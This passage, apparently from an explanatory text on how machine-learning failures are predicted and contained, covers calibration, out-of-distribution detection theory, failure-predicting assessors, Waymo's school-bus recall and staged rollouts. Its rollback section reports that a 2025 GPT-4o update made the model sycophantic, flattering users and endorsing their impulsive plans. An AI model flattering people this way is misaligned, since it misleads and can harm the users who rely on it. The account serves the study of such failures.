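Declining to answer on half of the pictures removes 70 of the 75 errors. But four of the remaining five errors are on pictures of bridges, where the network is more than 99.9% confident. Raising the confidence threshold from 99% to 99.9% therefore discards 199 correct answers and only one error, which increases the selective risk.

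The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a system that gives *C* correct and *E* wrong answers to *N* questions as

((1 − τ)*C* − τ*E*)/*N*

where τ is the required level of confidence. With τ = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine times as much as a correct one earns. The network scores 0.025 without a threshold, 0.060 with a threshold of 90%, and 0.045 with one of 99%. Declining everything scores zero.

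A developer may instead want a guaranteed maximum error rate. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a separate set of labelled examples to calculate an upper limit on the error rate at each threshold. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose limit is low enough. For example, five errors in 500 answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.1%, at 95% confidence, so the network in the table would not qualify for a guarantee of at most 1%. Any such guarantee assumes that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

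A score that works well on one kind of question may not on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared small language models' checks of their own answers with a score based on the average probability of the words in an answer. Removing the fifth of answers that self-checking rated least trustworthy reduced the error rate of one model, Qwen-7B, from 36.9% to 27.1% on a set of science questions, but only from 44.4% to 39.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Using the total probability of the answer instead reduced the TruthfulQA error rate to 37.5%.

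### Calibrated on average, overconfident in one group

A calibrated model, as explained earlier, is one whose confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure departures from this by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

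Suppose a network examines 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs and is 90% confident in every answer. It is right on 95% of the 800 with a chest drain and 70% of the 200 without one. That makes 760 + 140 = 900 correct answers, so its overall calibration error is zero. Yet it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the patients without a drain. If it is set to answer only when its confidence is at least 85%, it still answers all 200 of these cases and gets 30% of them wrong.

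A developer with a record of which patients had drains, and enough labelled examples from each group, could calculate the error for each group separately, then correct the model's confidence or set a higher threshold for patients without drains.

Calibration also doesn't show whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The X-ray network gives every answer the same confidence, so any threshold either accepts or rejects them all. The AUC here measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. For this network it is 0.5, the same as guessing.

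Language models can state their confidence in words, even before they attempt a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to succeed on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overconfidence seemed to be shrinking in newer Claude models, but the other two families showed no trend. The experiment excluded step-by-step reasoning so that models could not solve a task before giving their estimate.

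A model's activations may predict its failures better than its stated confidence does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the activations, to predict success before the model had written anything. The difficulty the probes detected differed systematically from what people find difficult, which fits the earlier evidence that people misjudge where models will fail. It also varied with how the model generated its answers, so a probe may need retraining when developers change the generation settings.

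### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs, might reveal the bridges in the first example, which confidence did not. It doesn't quite predict failure, because networks can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones, but it could still be a useful precaution if it worked reliably.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Training uses only familiar inputs. In use, an unknown share of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector must flag those and classify the rest. The paper calls the problem learnable if a single training method, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

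They prove that this is possible only if, for every α,

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × (lowest error on familiar inputs) + α × (lowest error on unfamiliar inputs)

The two errors on the right may come from different detectors, so the condition requires that a single detector can do practically as well on each kind of input as the best detector for that kind alone.

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose each input is a number, with familiar inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10 and unfamiliar ones from 8 to 18. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But in an even mixture, the best detector still gets 10% wrong, because it can't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs between 8 and 10. It should flag a 9 only if unfamiliar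 inputs are in the majority, and the training data contains no information about that.

It follows that no method works for all possible distributions, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors flag the same inputs. The result can be negative even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- For every input, at least one available detector would flag it.
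- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.
- The detectors have a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of inputs they can divide into "accept" and "flag" in every possible way.

A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible in ordinary classification, but it is an obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be interleaved too intricately for any available detector to separate them.

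For fully connected networks, in which each unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but even ALVINN's tiny camera image would have about 10^289 possible versions if each pixel could only be black or white. A proof that learning succeeds with enough examples is little help if the number needed could be that large.

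The result is more encouraging for a fixed, finite set of familiar distributions, such as a few standard image collections. Detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, one detector can be nearly the best on the familiar inputs and on every permitted kind of unfamiliar input at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can work when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

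One could object that the definition is too demanding because it penalises a detector for not knowing α. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore also studied the AUC, which doesn't depend on α, and found similar impossibility results. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxed the definition so that the guarantee no longer has to hold uniformly for all distributions, which made several of the impossible cases learnable, but not all.

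These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that a particular detector would miss a particular bridge. The detector might well flag a concrete barrier where the grass should be.

### Training a second model to predict failures

A developer can also collect a model's right and wrong answers and use them to train a second model, called an assessor, to predict whether the first model will succeed on a new input. The assessor makes its prediction before the first model answers, so the system can send the input elsewhere without running the first model.

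Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) argue in *PredictaBoard* that predictability is valuable in its own right. A car that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night may be safer than one that misses fewer overall but at unpredictable times, because the first car's driver can take over after dark.

Their benchmark therefore scores a language model and its assessor as a pair. The assessor predicts the model's chance of success on each question, and the system declines the questions with the lowest chances until the error rate on the rest falls below a chosen limit. The score is the share of questions that remain, so a model that always fails scores zero even though its failures are perfectly predictable.

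The researchers used the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a collection of 11,383 exam-style questions. They represented the wording of each question in four ways and, for each model, trained three simple classifiers on each representation to predict whether the model would answer correctly. This gave 492 pairs of a model and a classifier. Most of the classifiers did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUC near 0.7. Some pairs could answer a good share of the questions with at most 20% errors, but that limit is lenient, since the most accurate model already got 75% right without declining any questions. With a limit of 10%, the share dropped sharply, and with limits stricter than 5% it was close to zero.

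Scores were lower still when Pacchiardi and colleagues took assessors trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them on 5,761 questions from another benchmark, BIG-Bench-Hard. The best pairs differed from those on MMLU-Pro, so a developer could not have used the MMLU-Pro results to choose them in advance. The assessors were deliberately basic and used only the wording of the question, so their poor results may reflect their own limits more than how predictable the models are.

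### Measuring what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, got better forecasts by describing what each question requires instead of how it is worded. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales, which cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and complications such as how unusual the question is. A language model followed written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on every scale from 0 to 5 or more.

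They also gave each of 15 language models an ability score on every scale, equal to the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can both predict a failure and explain it. If a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the model will probably fail because the question requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2.

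To forecast more accurately, they trained an assessor for each model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared it with an assessor based on word embeddings and with a fine-tuned Llama model that read the whole question. In the harder tests, they excluded entire tasks or benchmarks from the assessor's training. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

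| AUC of the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, though training with them took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The ratings had the advantage on unfamiliar material, where the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The ratings' calibration error was also low, at 0.011 on familiar tasks and 0.037 on new benchmarks.

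The ratings lost accuracy too, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the general decline mainly to the assessor's training data, which lacked many combinations of demands and had few questions too hard for the best models. They expect broader data to close the gap but have not shown this.

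Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) have since published the study in a journal. Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is hard to compare with the table, which gives AUCs, because an AUC is not a percentage of correct forecasts. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have been correct 71% of the time.

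Researchers have built on this work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's rubrics to study propensities, meaning how models tend to behave rather than what they can do. *EarlyEval* (2026) applies the idea of an assessor to agents. After each step of a task, one predictor estimates the chance that the agent will succeed and another the chance that it will fail, so a developer can stop a test once its result is fairly clear. The predictors can judge agents that were not in their training data, but developers have to train a new pair for each benchmark.

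### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers often have many new inputs but no correct answers for them. If a model is calibrated on those inputs, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy, so developers can estimate its accuracy without labelling anything.

The X-ray network shows how this can go wrong. At the first hospital, 80% of the patients had a drain, and the network was right 90% of the time. Suppose a second hospital differs only in that 20% of its patients have a drain. The network is still right for 95% of patients with a drain and 70% of those without, so its overall accuracy there is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, but its average confidence is still 90%.

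Developers can also run two separately trained models on the new inputs and count how often they disagree. At least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. Developers can get a closer estimate by measuring on labelled data how errors relate to disagreements.

The image classifiers that D'Amour's team trained with different random seeds offer a rough test of whether disagreement between networks can predict their error rate. On ordinary pictures, two of the classifiers disagreed 16% of the time, and the group's average error rate was 24.1%, about 1.5 times as high. On the unusual photographs of ObjectNet, the same two disagreed 51% of the time. Multiplying by the same ratio predicts an error rate of about 77%, and the group's actual average was 74.1%. The prediction is impressively close for such a simple method, but this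 is only one pair of networks and one change of data.

Comparing the outputs of several models, as DeepXplore also does, can reveal errors when the models make different mistakes. It misses any mistake they share, such as the wrong answers that several language models gave to the same hard genetics questions.

No method can estimate a network's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without some assumption about that data. Suppose a vehicle records 1,000 unlabelled pictures in which the painted line indicates "right" and the grass indicates "left". A network that follows the grass is wrong on all of them if the line is correct and right on all of them if the grass is correct. The pictures are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the pictures and the network's answers must give the same estimate of accuracy for both.

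### When the monitor has the same gap

Developers often build these safeguards from the same data as the model. If that data contains no bridges, an assessor can't learn that the model fails on them, and developers who use the data to set a threshold can't see that bridges pass it. An out-of-distribution detector has a better chance because it is designed to flag inputs unlike those in the data. But many detectors use the model's own internal representation of the input, which may leave out the feature that makes a bridge different.

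Such a safeguard can still remove many ordinary errors, which leaves the unusual ones as a larger share of the remainder. In the earlier example of 10,000 road pictures, 50 showed bridges, and the network got 30 of those and 199 of the others wrong. Suppose an assessor trained without bridges catches 80% of the ordinary errors and none of the bridge errors. About 40 ordinary errors and 30 bridge errors remain. The total has fallen by more than two-thirds, but bridge pictures now account for 43% of the errors, up from 13%.

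## What is done in practice when failures cannot be located?

A monitor built from the same data as a model can have the same gaps, so evidence from an independent source helps. In 2025, for example, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed the software that November, and a year later the federal regulator was still asking whether the change had worked.

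### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo vehicle met such a bus in Atlanta. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, notes that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before.

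Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

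Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA. The cars had features meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release. The case fits well with Sculley and colleagues' warning about entanglement, since a change to one part of the system made an unchanged part harmful.

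Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall didn't take any cars off the road, because they all already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions.

The district also offered its buses for a joint test, which took place in early December, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour test, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). The district's head of transportation said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January,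 the district had counted 24 in total.

A school district official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning" and that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A ticket gives a human driver a reason to be more careful, but Waymo's cars share their software, so ticketing one car doesn't change how it drives until the company changes the software for all of them.

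The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't issue orders, opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

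### Did the repair work?

Some of the evidence against the repair is weaker than it sounds. The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said software updates were in place. But the correction did not reach every car until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The cars in those five cases may still have been running the old software. If so, the letter was misleading, but the violations would not show whether the correction worked.

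The update did not end illegal passes. The later violations are better evidence of this, because the whole fleet had the correction by then. On 1 December, for instance, a car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

It may still have made violations rarer. The district's count rose by five between mid-November and mid-January, a period that included the winter holidays. If schools were open for about five and a half weeks of that period, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight violations. Even with no change in the rate, there would be roughly a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer, so it is unclear from these figures whether the rate fell.

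NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the remedy does not settle this either, because the period after the remedy was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the remedy and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the remedy, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.8. The real numbers are not public, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the filing marks the total as confidential.

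Waymo's reply is hard to assess for a similar reason. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent encounters with stopped buses and no violations would put the violation rate below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Waymo said in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week, but a car can get a citation only if somebody catches it, so Waymo would need to publish how many of those encounters a camera recorded. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses had cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on people happening to see a violation.

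The comparison with human drivers lacks the same figures. Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, roughly calculated that they might be ten times worse. Austin's cameras still record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by people, but people also drive past far more buses than Waymo's cars do.

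There may also have been more than one fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour in the recall, all between 25 September and 14 November, when Austin alone had counted 19 violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Some of those may have happened before the August release.

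The public record also does not show how much of the fault lay in a learned component. Neural networks are commonly used to predict what other road users will do, but the recall report does not describe the method or mention training data. Koopman writes that he would expect a system trained end to end to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules, but he stresses that nobody outside the company knows the cause. Waymo may have collected data in December because it was short of examples of bus lights, or the collection may have been a routine check. The case is therefore good evidence that repairs are hard to verify, but it does not prove that there was a gap in the training data.

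### A wrong answer from a person

One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, which the board describes as passenger vehicles, also passed the bus during that stop.

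According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant gave the wrong answer, but the board has yet to determine the probable cause. The trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* therefore went too far with its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The board could also ask why the car needed help with a bus whose red lights were flashing, what the assistant could see, and whether one mistaken answer should be enough to send a car past an extended stop arm.

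The incident matters for any system that passes uncertain inputs to a person. The car cautiously stopped and asked, but still broke the law. If a system passes 1,000 difficult cases to people who get 2% of them wrong, 20 errors remain, however well it chose which cases to pass on.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, which arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Pomerleau's vehicle provides an example of each of the four combinations.

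| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A highway lined with grass | A snowy road, once tests had shown that the network couldn't handle it |
| Unknown | A road nobody had tried, on which the network would have steered well | The bridge, before the vehicle reached it |

For a known hazard, the developers change the system or restrict its use, then test it again. They search for unknown hazards with simulations, test drives and expert analysis, and treat any they find in the same way. To meet the standard, they need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, even though they may not have found every hazard. Gathering that evidence again raises the problem of how much testing is needed to rule out a rare failure.

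The table is useful for organising work, but it provides no way to measure what is in its bottom right-hand corner. It also depends on how finely somebody divides the scenarios. "A stopped school bus" was a familiar scenario long before August 2025, but the hazard was in a narrower one, in which the car had stopped correctly and then calculated that it was in the way. Waymo knew about this narrower scenario by October 2025. NHTSA is in effect asking whether the repair made it safe, and whether the later incidents belong to other scenarios that Waymo had not identified.

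### Limits on where a system may operate

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, which can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Narrowing the domain can prevent a failure even when nobody knows its cause, because this only requires knowing roughly when or where the failure occurs.

Austin's school district demanded a limit of this kind, asking Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from Topka (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo refused the district's demand. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its update had already made the cars better than human drivers in these situations.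 Koopman mentions less drastic measures, such as putting a safety driver in each car or using the bus-tracking software available online to keep away from buses.

Waymo's trouble on freeways led to limits on where its cars could drive. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides in four areas after its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. It returned to freeways in July, but in November three of its cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.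 Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets after the ban, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026).

The ban covers every freeway, although the incidents involved construction zones and police vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars entered construction zones partly because the system sometimes failed to recognise them, so a rule to avoid construction zones would have depended on the same unreliable recognition. A freeway ban can be enforced using the map. A ban on driving at certain hours is equally easy to enforce, because it needs only a clock.

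A car may recognise a hazard and still not respond safely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of cars that, on faster roads, detected a flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop.

Broad limits on where a system may operate make it less useful. A driverless taxi that is kept off freeways may need a longer route and cost more to use. Such limits also help most with hazards that somebody has already noticed, although a narrow domain leaves less room for unknown ones. If Pomerleau had restricted his vehicle to roads like the two miles it was trained on, it would not have reached the bridge, but it would also have been of little use.

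### Releasing in stages and rolling back

Developers can also limit the harm from an unknown failure by giving a new version to a few users first. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, and a new version fails badly on one in 10,000. If 1% of the answers come from the new version, it will fail about once a day. After three days, there is a 95% chance that at least one failure has occurred. A full release would have caused about 300 failures in that time, instead of about three. The developer can then go back to the old version, which is called a rollback.

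A rollback avoids much of the difficulty of repairing a network. Retraining can break answers that used to be right, but restoring the old weights and settings brings back the old behaviour, good and bad. Engineers can do this without finding the cause of the failure. However, a rollback also discards all the improvements in the new version.

None of this works unless somebody recognises the failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its tests, and that the small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none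 of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. It first changed the model's standing instructions, which it could do quickly. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This may have weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company presented this as an early assessment, but it could restore the old model without being sure of the cause.

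More users in the trial would probably not have helped. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattering answers, so a larger trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the test scores looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

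Waymo also introduced its school-bus correction in stages, over twelve days. That is long enough to notice if a correction makes things much worse, but too short to confirm that it works, because at Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, even an uncorrected fleet would have had only two or three. Rolling back to the software from before the 20 August release might have removed the fault described in the recall, but it would also have undone whatever that release had improved, and it would not have fixed any older fault.

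### What European law requires about gaps in data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to look for gaps in their data when they train systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They must examine whether enough suitable data is available, identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with this Regulation", and work out how to address them.

Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Where that purpose requires it, developers must also account for the particular place and setting in which people will use the system, as with an X-ray classifier trained at one hospital and sold to others.

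These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, so it would not have governed a case like Waymo's even in Europe.

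One objection is that the law requires something nobody can measure. To show that a dataset is representative, a developer has to know the deployment distribution, which may be unclear until people use the system. Estimating the missing mass, the probability of encountering a kind of case absent from the data, would not help a developer who had never thought of chest drains as a relevant category. The European Commission argued for postponing the high-risk requirements partly because the technical standards for meeting them were not ready.

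Under Article 10, only relevant gaps matter, the data are judged against the system's purpose, and they need to be complete only as far as possible. The objection would be decisive if developers had to prove that nothing was missing, but the article doesn't require that. Developers can already do much of what it does require. They can compare the hospitals, cameras and groups of patients in the data with those the system is meant for, hold back whole hospitals for testing, and record properties that specialists think might matter. D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease networks became less consistent on a fifth type of camera, and a list of the cameras in the training data would have been enough to show that this type was missing.

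A more serious worry is that a hospital or a regulator will take the resulting documents as evidence of safety, which is the mistake that Eyuboglu and colleagues warned about with slice discovery. A developer could list every gap that its staff thought of, close them all, and still have a network that fails badly on something else. Requiring developers to look for gaps and record them is reasonable, but it can't ensure that the list is complete. Article 72 of the Act, which requires developers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs in use, may therefore turn out to matter as much as Article 10.
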